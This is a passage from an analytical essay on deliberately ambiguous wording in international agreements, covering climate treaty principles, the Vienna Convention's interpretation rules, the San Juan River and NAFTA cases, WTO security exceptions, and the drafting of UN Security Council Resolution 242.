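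By 2011 governments were so divided over the principle that the decision launching the Paris negotiations did not mention it. They restored it in 2014 but added the phrase "in the light of different national circumstances", which the Paris Agreement repeats. According to Rajamani, China and India could argue that the phrase changed nothing of importance, while the United States could argue that a country's responsibilities would now change as its economy did. The Paris Agreement also dropped the lists of countries, so each government could decide for itself whether it counted as developed.

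In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion that favoured each side on a different point. The Court included historical emissions among the grounds for treating states differently, although Rajamani finds no compelling evidence in the treaties that the parties agreed to this. It also held that a country's status as developed or developing is not fixed. The opinion is not binding, but governments that disliked either conclusion can no longer present the question as entirely open.

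### A bargaining example

An example with invented figures shows when open wording is worth the risk. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to each of two sides and failing to reach one is worth nothing. If they insist on clear wording, the talks fail 40 percent of the time, so insisting is worth 6 to each side on average. Open wording guarantees a deal, but the sides may later dispute its meaning, and each would then lose 15.

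If the chance of a dispute is 20 percent, open wording is worth 10 minus 3, or 7, which is better than 6. If the chance is 30 percent, it is worth only 5.5, and the two sides would do better to insist on clear words. In general, open wording is better when

**p × c < f × v**

where p is the chance of a later dispute, c is what the dispute costs each side, f is the chance that insisting on clear words ends the talks, and v is the value of the deal. Here f × v is 4, so open wording stops being worthwhile when the chance of a dispute exceeds about 27 percent.

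Negotiators can see how close the talks are to failing, but they have to guess how likely a dispute is in ten years. They may also have less reason to care about a future dispute, because the minister who signs gets credit at once and a successor may have to handle the dispute.

The comparison becomes misleading when each side expects its own reading to prevail. Suppose the winner of the dispute also takes 10 from the loser. With even odds, the possible gain and loss cancel out, so a dispute still costs each side 15 on average. But if each side believes it has an 80 percent chance of winning, it expects a net gain of 6 from the transfer, and the dispute appears to cost only 9. They cannot both be right, because their chances of winning cannot add up to 160 percent.

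| Chance of a dispute | Clear wording | Open wording, true average | Open wording, as each side sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 7 | 8.2 |
| 30% | 6 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| 40% | 6 | 4 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 6 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

When the chance of a dispute is between about 27 and 44 percent, both sides choose open wording and are worse off on average. Such overconfidence is plausible, since each government's lawyers have usually spent months building the case for its reading. *Behavioral International Law and Economics* (van Aaken, 2014) treats systematic errors of judgement as a general reason to doubt that states design treaties as rationally as economic models assume.

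A dispute may also hurt one side more than the other. If the side that already holds what is in question would lose 5 in a dispute and the weaker side would lose 25, then at a 20 percent chance of a dispute, open wording is worth 9 to the holder and 5 to the weaker side. The average is still 7, but the weaker side would do better to insist on clear wording, even at the risk of getting no deal.

### Is hidden disagreement still disagreement?

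One objection to constructive ambiguity is that two governments have not agreed on anything if they sign the same words but mean different things by them. Thomas Leclerc, a legal scholar, makes this objection to "common but differentiated responsibilities" in a 2021 essay that the United States annexed to the same comments. He calls the political consensus on the phrase "a façade standing in for an absence of agreement on legal consequences". The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 imposed emission targets only on developed countries. The United States rejected it, Canada later withdrew, and Japan, New Zealand and Russia declined a second round of targets. Leclerc regards this resistance as evidence that states had never accepted what the phrase was supposed to require.

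The usual reply is that leaving a disagreement unresolved in one clause can make agreement possible on the rest. Leclerc grants that the phrase helped states reach the minimum consensus they needed to adopt the convention and the protocol. The convention requires every party to report its emissions, and it established the yearly conferences at which governments later negotiated the Paris Agreement. Neither provision depends on why rich countries should go first. But Leclerc doubts that the phrase was essential to bringing developing countries into the talks, because they had the most to lose from climate change and so already had a reason to come.

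The case for leaving a term open is strongest when the parties know what they have left unsettled and the rest of the deal is valuable without it. The climate negotiators of 1992 met the first condition, since they had argued about why countries should have different obligations and chosen wording that avoided the question. They met the second only partly, because the convention could operate without an agreed reason, but governments could not divide up further emission cuts without returning to the same argument.

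## Who decides later what an open term means?

The governments that adopted the climate convention in 1992 left open why rich countries should act first, and in 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) gave its own answer. Whoever interprets an open term may settle a question that its drafters avoided. *Article 31*, a commentary on the main rule for interpreting treaties, points out that no legal text is so perfect that it never raises doubts about its scope. An open term leaves more for later readers to decide, which gives them more power. International law has fairly detailed rules on how to interpret a treaty, but often nobody has clear authority to apply them.

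### The rules of interpretation

The rules are in Articles 31 to 33 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. An interpreter can follow them as a series of steps:

1. Start from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in good faith.
2. Read the words in context. This includes the rest of the treaty, its preamble and annexes, and any related agreement that all the parties made when they concluded it.
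3. Consider the treaty's object and purpose.
4. Take account of any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means, any later practice that establishes such an agreement, and other rules of international law that apply between them.
5. Consult supplementary means, chiefly the drafting records and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty. These can confirm a reading. They can determine one only if the earlier steps leave the meaning ambiguous or obscure, or lead to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.
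6. If the treaty has several authentic language versions, presume that they mean the same. If a difference remains after the other steps, choose the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's purpose.

The first four steps come from Article 31. Despite the numbering, an interpreter weighs them together, in what the ICJ describes as "a single combined operation". Drafting history ranks lower, under Article 32, and Le Bouthillier (2011), in *The Vienna Conventions on the Law of Treaties*, contrasts such supplementary means with the primary ones in Article 31. The convention covers only treaties, but lawyers apply its rules to Security Council resolutions by analogy.

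Later practice can lead to an interpretation far from a treaty's literal wording. The UN Charter requires "the concurring votes of the permanent members" for the Security Council's substantive decisions, which seems to mean that an abstention by one of them blocks a resolution. From the Council's early years, its members treated abstentions as not blocking resolutions. Other UN members accepted this, and the ICJ endorsed it in 1971. One state's conduct is not enough, however. If a state has always read a clause in its own favour while others objected, its practice is evidence that the parties disagree about what the clause means.

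Drafting records are least useful for terms that negotiators left ambiguous on purpose, because there was no shared meaning to record. The record of "common but differentiated responsibilities", for example, may prove only that the drafters disagreed.

When the language versions of a treaty differ, a court may have to decide what it means. In 2001 Germany and the United States disagreed about whether the ICJ's interim orders are binding. The English text of the Court's statute refers to measures that "ought to be taken", which sounds like advice, while the French "doivent être prises" is closer to "must be taken". The Court relied on the statute's purpose, which is to enable it to settle disputes, and held that the orders are binding.

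### Who applies the rules

The Vienna Convention does not designate anyone to interpret treaties. The parties together have the most authority, since they made the treaty and could amend it, but they must all agree. A single government interprets its commitments whenever it acts on them. Its reading does not bind the others, though it may prevail for years if nobody can challenge it. A government can also change its reading, as the United States did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1985.

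Many treaties set up a committee or a regular conference of the parties, and some let that body interpret terms or, as some AI laws also allow, update definitions. Where an international court has jurisdiction, its judgment binds only the parties to the case, though later readers tend to follow its reasoning.

Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, observe that precision, though a sign of high legalization, may go with a low level of delegation. A precise text leaves an international body less to decide. They also count grants of authority to collective bodies of states as delegation, and argue that the extent of delegation depends on the legal effect of a body's decisions and on the body's independence. A court that can issue binding judgments therefore gains much more authority from an open term than a conference at which every government has a veto.

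### "Comercio" on the San Juan River

In 1858 Costa Rica and Nicaragua agreed on a border along the lower San Juan River. Nicaragua received sovereignty over the water, and Costa Rica, which owns one bank, received a perpetual right of free navigation "con objetos de comercio". In the mid-1990s Nicaragua began charging fees for passengers on Costa Rican boats and making the boats stop at army posts. In 1998 it barred boats carrying Costa Rican police. Costa Rica took the dispute to court in 2005.

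The ICJ (2009) applied the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation even though Nicaragua had never joined the convention and the border treaty was 111 years older than it. The court regards the rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Only the Spanish text of the border treaty was authentic, so the judges did not have to reconcile it with another version.

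"Objetos" is ambiguous. Nicaragua translated the phrase as "with articles of trade", which would have limited the right to carrying goods, and Costa Rica translated it as "for the purposes of commerce". The Court settled this mainly from context. The sentence continues with "whether with Nicaragua or with the interior of Costa Rica", which makes sense after "commerce" but hardly any after "articles of trade". Three other pieces of evidence supported Costa Rica:

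- Another article of the treaty used "objetos" to mean purposes.
- An unratified peace treaty of 1857 between the same two states had used a different phrase, "artículos de comercio", for goods.
- In 1887, when the two governments each sent an English translation to US President Grover Cleveland for an arbitration, both had written "for the purposes of commerce".

The meaning of "comercio" itself was harder to settle. Nicaragua argued that in 1858 the word meant trade in goods. It admitted that carrying passengers on the river was then a profitable business, but said people did not commonly call this commerce. Costa Rica cited nineteenth-century editions of the Royal Spanish Academy's dictionary, which also defined the word as communication and dealings between peoples. That reading extended the right to journeys by villagers and by officials visiting them. The Court rejected it because it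 would have covered nearly all navigation and left the words "for the purposes of commerce" with almost no effect.

The judges held that the present meaning of "comercio" applied, without deciding what the word had meant in 1858. They reasoned that it was a generic term, one that names a class of activity, in a treaty of unlimited duration. Parties that use such a term in such a treaty "must be presumed, as a general rule" to have intended its meaning to evolve. Costa Rican boats could therefore carry paying passengers, including tourists, but the term did not cover government boats on non-commercial public business.

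The presumption has limits. The Court mentioned earlier cases in which it had kept a term's original meaning, such as "dispute" in an 1836 treaty between the United States and Morocco. It took its reasoning on generic terms from a 1978 judgment about "territorial status" in a Greek reservation to a treaty. *Case Concerning the Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2011), a commentary on the river judgment, notes that lawyers had associated evolving interpretation mainly with human rights treaties and that it had been less evident elsewhere in international law.

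One judge, Leonid Skotnikov, thought the presumption was unnecessary. Costa Rican tour boats had used the river for at least a decade, and Nicaragua had regulated them without denying their right to be there. He took this later practice as establishing an agreement between the two states. He reached the same result for tourists, but relied on what both states had done rather than on an assumption about what their ministers had intended in 1858.

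### "Fair and equitable treatment"

Investment treaties protect foreign investors and often let them bring claims against the host government before arbitrators. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between Canada, Mexico and the United States promised investors treatment "in accordance with international law, including fair and equitable treatment". Customary law already guaranteed foreigners a minimum standard of treatment, and NAFTA's text did not make clear whether fair and equitable treatment was part of that minimum or an additional duty.

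Arbitrators interpreted "fair and equitable treatment" in NAFTA's Article 1105 broadly, in favor of investors. In 2000 the majority in *S.D. Myers v. Canada* held that Canada's breach of NAFTA's rule against discrimination essentially established a breach of Article 1105 as well. In April 2001 the tribunal in *Pope & Talbot v. Canada* ruled that governments owed investors fairness in addition to the minimum standard under customary international law.

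The three governments reacted less than four months later. Their trade ministers, meeting as the NAFTA Free Trade Commission, which has the power to interpret the agreement, issued *Notes of Interpretation of Certain Chapter 11 Provisions* (2001). According to the notes, fair and equitable treatment requires nothing beyond the customary minimum, and a breach of another provision does not establish a breach of that standard. IISD (2001), a Canadian research institute, explained that such interpretations bind all future tribunals and arguably those already sitting.

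The *Pope & Talbot* tribunal was still working out damages. In 2002 it indicated that the ministers had amended the treaty rather than interpreted it, but it found that Canada had also breached the narrower standard and awarded the investor less than half a million US dollars. The US State Department (2002) objected that NAFTA did not authorize tribunals to disregard the commission. Brower argues in *Why the FTC Notes of Interpretation Constitute a Partial Amendment of NAFTA* that the notes went beyond interpretation.

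The distinction between an amendment and an interpretation matters because an amendment needs approval under each country's domestic procedures, whereas three ministers can sign an interpretation on their own. Canada was also changing the meaning of a clause while defending a case under it. In the governments' favour, they, not the investors, were the parties to the treaty, and each gave up some protection for its own investors abroad.

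The notes replaced one open term with another, since no treaty spells out the customary minimum standard. Starting with *Mondev v. United States* in late 2002, tribunals accepted the notes but held that custom had developed since the 1920s, when arbitrators decided the cases that governments liked to cite. Arbitrators again had to decide how far it had developed.

The European Union and Canada tried a list instead. Under Article 8.10 of their trade agreement, as the Government of Canada's *Text of the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement* shows, a government breaches the duty of fair and equitable treatment through:

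- denial of justice
- a fundamental breach of due process
- manifest arbitrariness
- targeted discrimination on manifestly wrongful grounds
- abusive treatment of investors.

Only the two parties can add to the list. A joint committee can also adopt interpretations that bind the tribunal. It can choose the date from which they apply, so the parties have at least provided for the timing problem that arose in *Pope & Talbot*.

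The items on the list are still standards. IELP Blog's *Fair and Equitable Treatment/Manifest Arbitrariness in the new EU-Mexico Global Agreement* (2018) asks what makes arbitrariness "manifest". The tribunal may also consider whether a government made a specific promise to attract an investment and then broke it. Much of the wording comes from arbitrators. *Fair and Equitable Treatment*, a book chapter on the clause, notes that the wording is similar to NAFTA tribunals' interpretations of that treaty's own clause. The two parties kept much of what arbitrators had written and took control of later additions. It is hard to judge how well the list restrains a tribunal, because the parties excluded the investment tribunal when they began applying the agreement provisionally in 2017.

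### From "dangerous" interference to 1.5°C

The 1992 climate convention aims to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" ("anthropogenic" means caused by humans). Science alone cannot make "dangerous" precise. Researchers can estimate the damage at each level of warming, but governments have to decide how much they will accept.

The parties supplied numbers in stages. At Cancún in 2010 they agreed that warming should stay below 2°C. The Paris Agreement of 2015 set a goal of keeping warming "well below 2°C" and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. At Glasgow in 2021 they resolved to pursue those efforts, and in 2023 they encouraged all parties to submit emission targets aligned with 1.5°C.

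In its July 2025 advisory opinion, the ICJ treated the 2021 and 2023 conference decisions as later agreements on the meaning of the Paris Agreement. It concluded that 1.5°C had become the parties' "agreed primary temperature goal". Conference decisions are often not binding, but under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties they can change the interpretation of a binding treaty. A sceptic could answer that the 2021 Glasgow decision only repeats the Paris wording about pursuing efforts, which hardly proves that the parties had given 1.5°C priority over the "well below 2°C" goal. The Court also relied on a provision that calls for emission cuts based on the best available science.

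Each party to the Paris Agreement sets its own national pledge, and some governments argued before the Court that the content was therefore "self-defined". The agreement provides that each new pledge "will" go further than the last and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition", a phrase it does not define. The Court held that "will" was prescriptive here, reasoning that the rules on transparency and accounting would be meaningless if governments could pledge whatever they liked. Each government must do its utmost, and the pledges "when taken together" must be capable of achieving the temperature goal. Each must also take measures reasonably capable of fulfilling its pledge, but does not have to guarantee success.

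These duties are firmer than many governments had assumed, but the Court did not specify how much any country must cut. The standard varies with historical emissions, level of development and national circumstances, so a government cannot tell from the collective requirement whether its own pledge is enough.

In May 2026 the UN General Assembly backed the International Court of Justice's climate opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions, according to UN Geneva's *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling* (2026). BSS, the Bangladeshi state news agency, reported that negotiators had altered the resolution's text significantly beforehand. The large majority carries political weight, but the vote is unlikely to count as a later agreement between the parties to the Paris Agreement, because two of them, Russia and Saudi Arabia, voted against it.

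The parties' conference could have endorsed the Court's reading or set it aside, but in November 2026 it did neither. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the talks in Antalya ended without agreement on a general "pact". Governments also failed to agree on guidance about the features of national pledges, according to Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network. That item passes automatically to the next session.

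### Self-judging clauses

A self-judging clause makes a state's own assessment part of the legal test. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's withdrawal clause does this with the words "if it decides". States keep some power of self-interpretation under such a clause even once a court has jurisdiction, whereas they lose that power under an ordinary vague term.

When a treaty clause lets a government judge for itself whether an action is justified, the extent of that power depends on which parts of the clause the self-judging phrase covers. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a government take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" and then lists three kinds of action. Two concern nuclear materials and military supplies, and the third covers action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".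 If "which it considers" applies to the entire provision, a government can escape its trade obligations by invoking security. If it applies only to necessity, a panel can check whether there was a war or an emergency.

The friendship treaty between Nicaragua and the United States allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. In a 1986 case between the two countries, the ICJ decided for itself whether American measures met that test. It attached importance to the absence of the words "it considers", which come before "necessary" in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

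No trade panel ruled on the question until 2019, in a case that Ukraine had brought in 2016 against Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia to reach other countries. Russia, supported by the United States, denied that the panel had any power to review its security claim. The World Trade Organization (WTO) panel held that the existence of an emergency is an objective fact, and it found confirmation in the negotiating records of the 1940s. It left governments to define their security interests and decide what is necessary, as long as they act in good faith. A government must explain the interests at stake, and its measures must be at least plausibly connected to them. Russia won because the panel found that Russia's relations with Ukraine since 2014 amounted to an emergency.

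Later panels used much the same approach. The Saudi case in the table concerned an identically worded exception in the WTO agreement on intellectual property.

| Measure | Panel report | Emergency? | Security defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian limits on Ukrainian transit | 2019 | Yes | Succeeded |
| Saudi measures affecting a Qatari broadcaster | 2020 | Yes | Failed only on the refusal to prosecute piracy |
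| US steel and aluminium tariffs | 2022 | No | Failed |
| US origin labels for Hong Kong goods | 2022 | No | Failed |

The Saudi result shows that the good-faith test has some force. The panel accepted that Saudi Arabia could bar the broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers while the two countries had cut off relations, but it saw no plausible link between national security and tolerating a pirate channel.

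The United States rejected the 2022 reports and maintained that no panel may review its security decisions. It appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had had too few members to hear cases since 2019 because Washington was blocking appointments. A report under appeal has no legal effect until the Appellate Body rules, so the United States kept its own interpretation in practice.

### Do courts rewrite the bargain?

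Critics accuse international courts of using open terms to impose obligations that states never accepted. The river judgment gives them some support. The ICJ said that parties using generic terms are "necessarily" aware that the meaning will probably evolve, but it cited nothing the negotiators of 1858 had said about this. Opinio Juris' *Milanovic on the ICJ's Method of Treaty Interpretation* (2009) discusses the international lawyer Marko Milanovic's view that the Court's account of interpretation was confused. The Court's presumption is also hard to rebut, because negotiators seldom record that they want a word's meaning to stay the same.

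Defenders of the courts reply that states chose the generic words and could have chosen others. The negotiators on the San Juan had used "artículos de comercio" only months earlier, and the drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty used a fixed date in 1967 to define which states count as nuclear-weapon states. A fixed meaning also does not necessarily preserve the original bargain. If "comercio" covered only the trade of 1858, Costa Rica's perpetual right would have lost value as business on the river changed, and Nicaragua would have gained from a development that neither side had bargained over.

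This defence is convincing for "comercio" but much weaker for deliberate ambiguity. Two governments that write "commerce" may well both expect the word to cover new kinds of trade. If they sign a phrase because each reads it differently, there is no common intention for a court to find, and a ruling gives one of them something the other had refused. The ICJ came close to doing this when it included historical emissions among the grounds for treating states differently, because some developed countries had denied responsibility for those emissions in the original negotiations. "Fair and equitable treatment" falls in between. The NAFTA governments chose loose words and gave arbitrators jurisdiction over them, but their quick reaction suggests that they had not expected the consequences to be so large.

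A questionable ruling matters less if the parties can correct it. NAFTA had three parties, all likely defendants, and a commission that could issue binding interpretations. The Paris Agreement has more than 190 parties, which decide by consensus, so a few determined governments can block any correction. A court's reading of a treaty with that many parties is likely to remain the leading one even if a large minority of them dislikes it.

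Governments can also protect themselves in advance by withholding jurisdiction. In 2001 Nicaragua declared that it would no longer let the ICJ interpret treaties signed before the end of 1901, which would have excluded the river treaty. It then agreed to suspend the declaration for three years if Costa Rica did not sue in that period. Costa Rica sued once the three years were over, and Nicaragua did not contest jurisdiction. If courts read open terms too boldly, more governments may make such declarations and keep them in force, which would again leave each state to interpret its own promises.

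## What did the missing article in Resolution 242 do?

Security Council Resolution 242 of November 1967 calls for Israeli withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text has neither "the" nor "all" before "territories", and governments and lawyers still disagree about whether Israel may therefore keep some of the land. No court has given a binding ruling on the question. The negotiators left drafts, speeches and memoirs, which provide more evidence than usual of what they intended the wording to do.

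### Five months of drafting

In June 1967 Israel defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria in six days. It captured the Sinai Peninsula and the Gaza Strip from Egypt, the West Bank and East Jerusalem from Jordan, and the Golan Heights from Syria. Until then, armistice lines drawn in 1949 had separated the two sides. A Soviet proposal for Israel to withdraw behind those lines won six votes in the Security Council that month, three short of the nine it needed.

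The General Assembly then took up the matter. Lynk's *Conceived in Law* describes two drafts that it voted on in July, one from Latin American and Caribbean states and one from Yugoslavia and other non-aligned countries. Both called for a complete withdrawal, and each won a simple majority but not the required two-thirds.

Also in July, the American ambassador to the UN, Arthur Goldberg, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, reached a tentative agreement that combined withdrawal with the right of every state to exist in peace. Arab governments rejected it because they would have had to acknowledge Israel's right to exist without gaining anything for the Palestinian refugees. Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, also opposed it. The two superpowers later argued over whether the agreed text had specified a return to the positions held before 5 June.

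By November the negotiations had moved back to the Security Council, where members circulated several rival drafts.

| Draft | Extent of withdrawal | Clause on taking territory by force |
|---|---|---|
| Latin American, July | "all the territories" | Occupation or acquisition should not be recognized |
| India, Mali and Nigeria, 7 November | "all the territories" | Occupation or acquisition is inadmissible |
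| United States, 7 November | "occupied territories" | None |
| Britain, 16 November | "territories occupied in the recent conflict" | Acquisition is inadmissible |
| Soviet Union, 20 November | Return to pre-war positions | Seizure is inadmissible |

The British ambassador, Lord Caradon, judged that none of the earlier drafts could pass, so he combined parts of them. McHugo's *Resolution 242* uses the British mission's files to show how. Caradon started from the American text, knowing that Arab governments feared it would not require a full withdrawal. To reassure them, he added the words "in the recent conflict" and a preamble on acquiring territory by war.

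Eban protested that the phrase "in the recent conflict" turned the clause into "a mathematically precise formula for restoring the June 4 Map". The American, Canadian and Danish delegates jointly asked Caradon to delete both additions, but he kept them. Israel lost these two arguments over the wording, but the one it won, over "the" and "all", became much better known.

Israel's ambassador to the UN, Gideon Rafael, recalled that Caradon had tried to put "the" before "territories" and backed down under American and Israeli pressure. According to Israeli accounts, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, also asked President Lyndon Johnson to accept "all" before "territories", and Johnson refused.

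According to Lynk, Caradon then recommended the text to the Americans and Israelis by pointing out its indefinite wording, and to the Arab, Soviet and non-aligned delegations by stressing its preamble. McHugo adds that Caradon privately assured Arab diplomats that the phrase covered all the territories taken in the war.

### The vote of 22 November 1967

In the preamble of *Resolution 242* (1967), the UN Security Council emphasizes "the inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war". The resolution's first paragraph lists two principles for a lasting peace: the withdrawal of Israeli forces, and an end to belligerency, with respect for every state's right to live "within secure and recognized boundaries". In the third paragraph, the Council asks the Secretary-General to send a representative to help the parties reach "a peaceful and accepted settlement".

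All fifteen members voted for the British draft. The official record, the UN Security Council's *1382nd Meeting* (1967), shows that the sponsors of the other drafts did not press for a vote on them, so the Council never voted in November on whether to add "the" or "all". Eugene Rostow, an American under-secretary of state at the time, later wrote that motions to add the words "were all defeated" in the Assembly and the Council. His account fits the votes of June and July, but in November the United States and Israel kept the words out through private negotiation.

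Before the vote, the Indian delegate said that his government understood the draft to mean withdrawal from "all the territories", though it did not rule out "mutual territorial adjustments". Caradon replied that every delegation was entitled to its own interpretation but that "it is only the resolution that will bind us". He called its wording clear but did not explain what it meant.

After the vote, Eban told the Indian delegate that any word missing from the text was missing because the negotiators had "deliberately concluded that it should not be there". The Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, then endorsed India's reading. Goldberg said that he had voted for the resolution "and not for each and every speech". The disagreement was therefore public within hours of the vote.

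### The case for partial withdrawal

Lapidoth (2011), in *Security Council Resolution 242*, sets out the argument that Israel need not leave all the territories. The English clause requires withdrawal "from territories", which Israel can satisfy without leaving every one of them. Earlier drafts had contained the words "all the territories", so negotiators had that wording available and chose not to use it.

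Lapidoth argues that the call for "secure and recognized boundaries" supports this reading. It would have been pointless if Israel had to return to the lines of 4 June, because the location of the boundaries would already have been settled. The pre-war lines were also not legal borders. The 1949 armistice agreements stated, at Arab insistence, that the lines were not political or territorial boundaries.

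Lapidoth reads the preamble narrowly. In law, occupying land differs from acquiring it, because an occupier holds it temporarily and gains no title. India, Mali and Nigeria had proposed declaring "occupation or acquisition" by conquest inadmissible, but the final text mentions only acquisition. On this view, Israel could lawfully stay until a peace treaty fixed the border, and its title to any land it kept would then come from the treaty, not the war. Rosenne, in *Understanding UN Security Council Resolution 242 of November 22, 1967*, goes further, arguing that the principle applies to aggressors, not to a state that captures land in self-defence.

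Several of the text's negotiators later supported this side. The Jewish Chronicle reprints their statements, as collected by CAMERA, a pro-Israel advocacy group. George Brown, British foreign secretary during the negotiations, said in 1970 that the missing article "means that Israel will not withdraw from all the territories". In a 1976 interview Caradon called the 1967 line "a rotten line" because it marked only where troops happened to stop in the 1948 war. He said elsewhere that he had deliberately omitted "the" so as not to make that line a permanent frontier.

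These statements do not all support the same conclusion. Goldberg wrote in 1985 that the resolution "neither commands nor prohibits total withdrawal", which leaves the whole question to negotiation. Caradon thought the old line needed correcting, but as Lynk points out, he meant small changes that would benefit both sides, such as straightening the border near Latrun and Tulkarm. Caradon wrote in 1981 that conquest could not justify annexing territory on the Arab side of the line.

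McHugo also cautions that retired diplomats may misremember or may be defending a later policy, so he gives more weight to what delegates said in the Council.

### The case for full withdrawal

McHugo and Lynk start from the preamble, which emphasizes that international law no longer allows a state to gain territory by conquest. Both argue that this rule applies even to a state that fought in self-defence. It would be strange for the Council to emphasize the rule and then let Israel keep part of the territory it had captured, especially since the whole resolution is grammatically one sentence. Lynk argues that the Council would have had to make any such exception explicit.

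McHugo also disputes the grammatical argument. In English, a plural noun without an article often refers to every member of a class. He imagines a park with the notice "Dogs must be kept on the lead near ponds in the park", which no dog owner would take to mean only some dogs or some ponds. Resolution 242 itself calls for free navigation "through international waterways in the area", and nobody thinks this covers only some of them. The words "in the recent conflict" identify a definite group of territories, so withdrawing from only some of them would be partial compliance.

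The comparison with the park notice is good evidence of how English is normally read, but weaker evidence of what the missing word meant in this negotiation. Nobody had lobbied to keep "all" out of the park notice, and no government fought to keep it out of the clause on waterways. When both sides know that a word is in dispute and one of them succeeds in excluding it, a reader can reasonably attach some meaning to its absence.

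The speeches in the Council give the full-withdrawal reading more support. McHugo counts ten of the fifteen members as expressing it, and Lynk counts eight that did so explicitly and two in more muted terms. Both counts seem high. In the record, five members clearly spoke of withdrawal from all the territories: Bulgaria, India, Mali, Nigeria and the Soviet Union. Ethiopia came close, and France made the same point by relying on the French text. Brazil rejected the acquisition of territory by force but allowed for freely agreed border changes.

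Argentina's speech can support either side. Its delegate hoped that Israel would leave all the territories, but he "would have preferred a clearer text", such as the Latin American one. Because he regretted that the text was unclear, his speech is weak evidence that it clearly required full withdrawal. Still, no Council member claimed on 22 November that Israel could keep any of the land. The United States, the member most likely to think so, said only that other delegates' speeches did not bind it.

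There is also evidence that the Soviet government knew the risk it was taking. During the debates before the vote, Kuznetsov complained that there was "much leeway for different interpretations" under which Israel could choose how far to withdraw. He then voted for the resolution and announced the reading he preferred. Rosenne quotes the complaint as an admission and wrongly places it after the vote.

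The "some" and "all" readings are closer than they sound. McHugo accepts that the parties can move the border if they negotiate freely and as equals, and Lapidoth accepts that Israel cannot simply annex what it holds. They disagree about what happens without an agreement. If the resolution requires full withdrawal, the line of 4 June is the starting point and Israel needs its neighbours' consent for every change. If the resolution does not, there is no fixed starting point, and Israel may remain until the parties agree on a border. Because Israel already held the land, this difference mattered a great deal in any negotiation.

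### The French text

The French text of Resolution 242 is as authentic as the English one. It calls for withdrawal "des territoires occupés", which most readers would translate as "from the occupied territories". The French delegate, Armand Bérard, told the Security Council that the French text left no room for ambiguity on this point.

Lapidoth replies that "des" can be either a contraction of "de" and "les", meaning "from the", or the plural indefinite article, as in "des livres", "some books". But French normally drops that indefinite article after the preposition "de", so withdrawal from some unspecified territories would be "retrait de territoires occupés". Rosenne, who also favours partial withdrawal, concedes that "des territoires" has a definite meaning and calls the phrase a mistranslation.

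The British and American governments raised the problem with the UN Secretariat and with France as soon as the French text appeared. According to Rostow, they were told that French offered no better solution. French uses the definite article in many places where English uses none, so a translator could have written "des" to make the French sound natural, without intending to change the meaning. That would explain the word choice, but delegates who relied on the French text still voted for that wording.

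The rule that interpreters should reconcile a treaty's language versions can support either reading of the withdrawal clause. Lapidoth considers the English clear and the French ambiguous, so she reads the French to fit the English. If instead the English is ambiguous and the French clear, as Lynk's argument implies, the only meaning the two texts share is full withdrawal.

Lapidoth also gives priority to the English text because Caradon drafted the resolution in English and ten of the fifteen Council members used that language, compared with three that used French. Eban took the same view on the day of the vote and said he would send his government only the English text.

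### How lawyers read Council resolutions

The rules of treaty interpretation apply to Security Council resolutions only by analogy. Fifteen governments adopt a resolution on behalf of the whole UN membership, sometimes within days, and the states most affected may have no vote. Israel, Egypt, Jordan and Syria took part in the November 1967 debate but could not vote.

In 1998 Michael Wood, a British government lawyer, published one of the few studies of how to interpret Security Council resolutions. In McHugo's summary, Wood advises interpreters to begin with the principles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties but to give more weight than usual to the circumstances in which the Council acted and to the preparatory work. Small points of language should matter less, because diplomats often draft resolutions in haste and for political effect. Wood also warns that preambles tend to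 become a "dumping ground" for proposals that members would not accept in the main text.

The ICJ took a similar approach in its 2010 advisory opinion on Kosovo. It held that interpreting a resolution may require looking at members' statements when they adopted it, other resolutions on the same subject, and the later practice of UN bodies and affected states.

Wood's advice weakens both readings of Resolution 242, because the argument for partial withdrawal depends heavily on a missing article and the argument for full withdrawal on a preamble. McHugo answers that this resolution was exceptional, because the negotiators fought over single words and many delegates expressly used the preamble to explain the withdrawal clause. That is a good answer, but it also supports the argument for partial withdrawal, because if the negotiators chose each word carefully, they were also careful about what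 they left out, including the article.

Lawyers also disagree about how binding the resolution is. The Council adopted it under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, so it was probably a recommendation. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, however, the ICJ held that resolutions can bind states even outside the Charter's enforcement chapter, depending on their terms, the discussions leading to them and the surrounding circumstances. Lapidoth quotes this opinion in *Security Council Resolution 242 at Twenty Five*, but notes that this broader view of the Council's powers was not the prevailing one in 1967.

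In October 1973, after another war, the Council adopted Resolution 338, which called on the parties to implement Resolution 242 "in all of its parts". McHugo thinks this made Resolution 242 binding, while Lapidoth thinks it reinforced a duty to negotiate in good faith without prescribing the outcome.

The drafting history best supports Goldberg's 1985 view that the clause neither requires nor prohibits total withdrawal. The governments that voted for it knew they had no common intention about the extent of withdrawal. McHugo and Lynk have a stronger argument when they say that conquest gives Israel no title to the land, because that rule comes from general international law and would apply even without Caradon's preamble.

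### Later use of the words

Egypt, Jordan and Israel accepted the resolution and agreed to work with the UN's representative, the Swedish diplomat Gunnar Jarring. According to Palquest, an online encyclopedia of the Palestine question, Jarring had given up by early 1973. That October, Egypt and Syria went to war against Israel. Syria accepted Resolution 242 only indirectly, by accepting Resolution 338.

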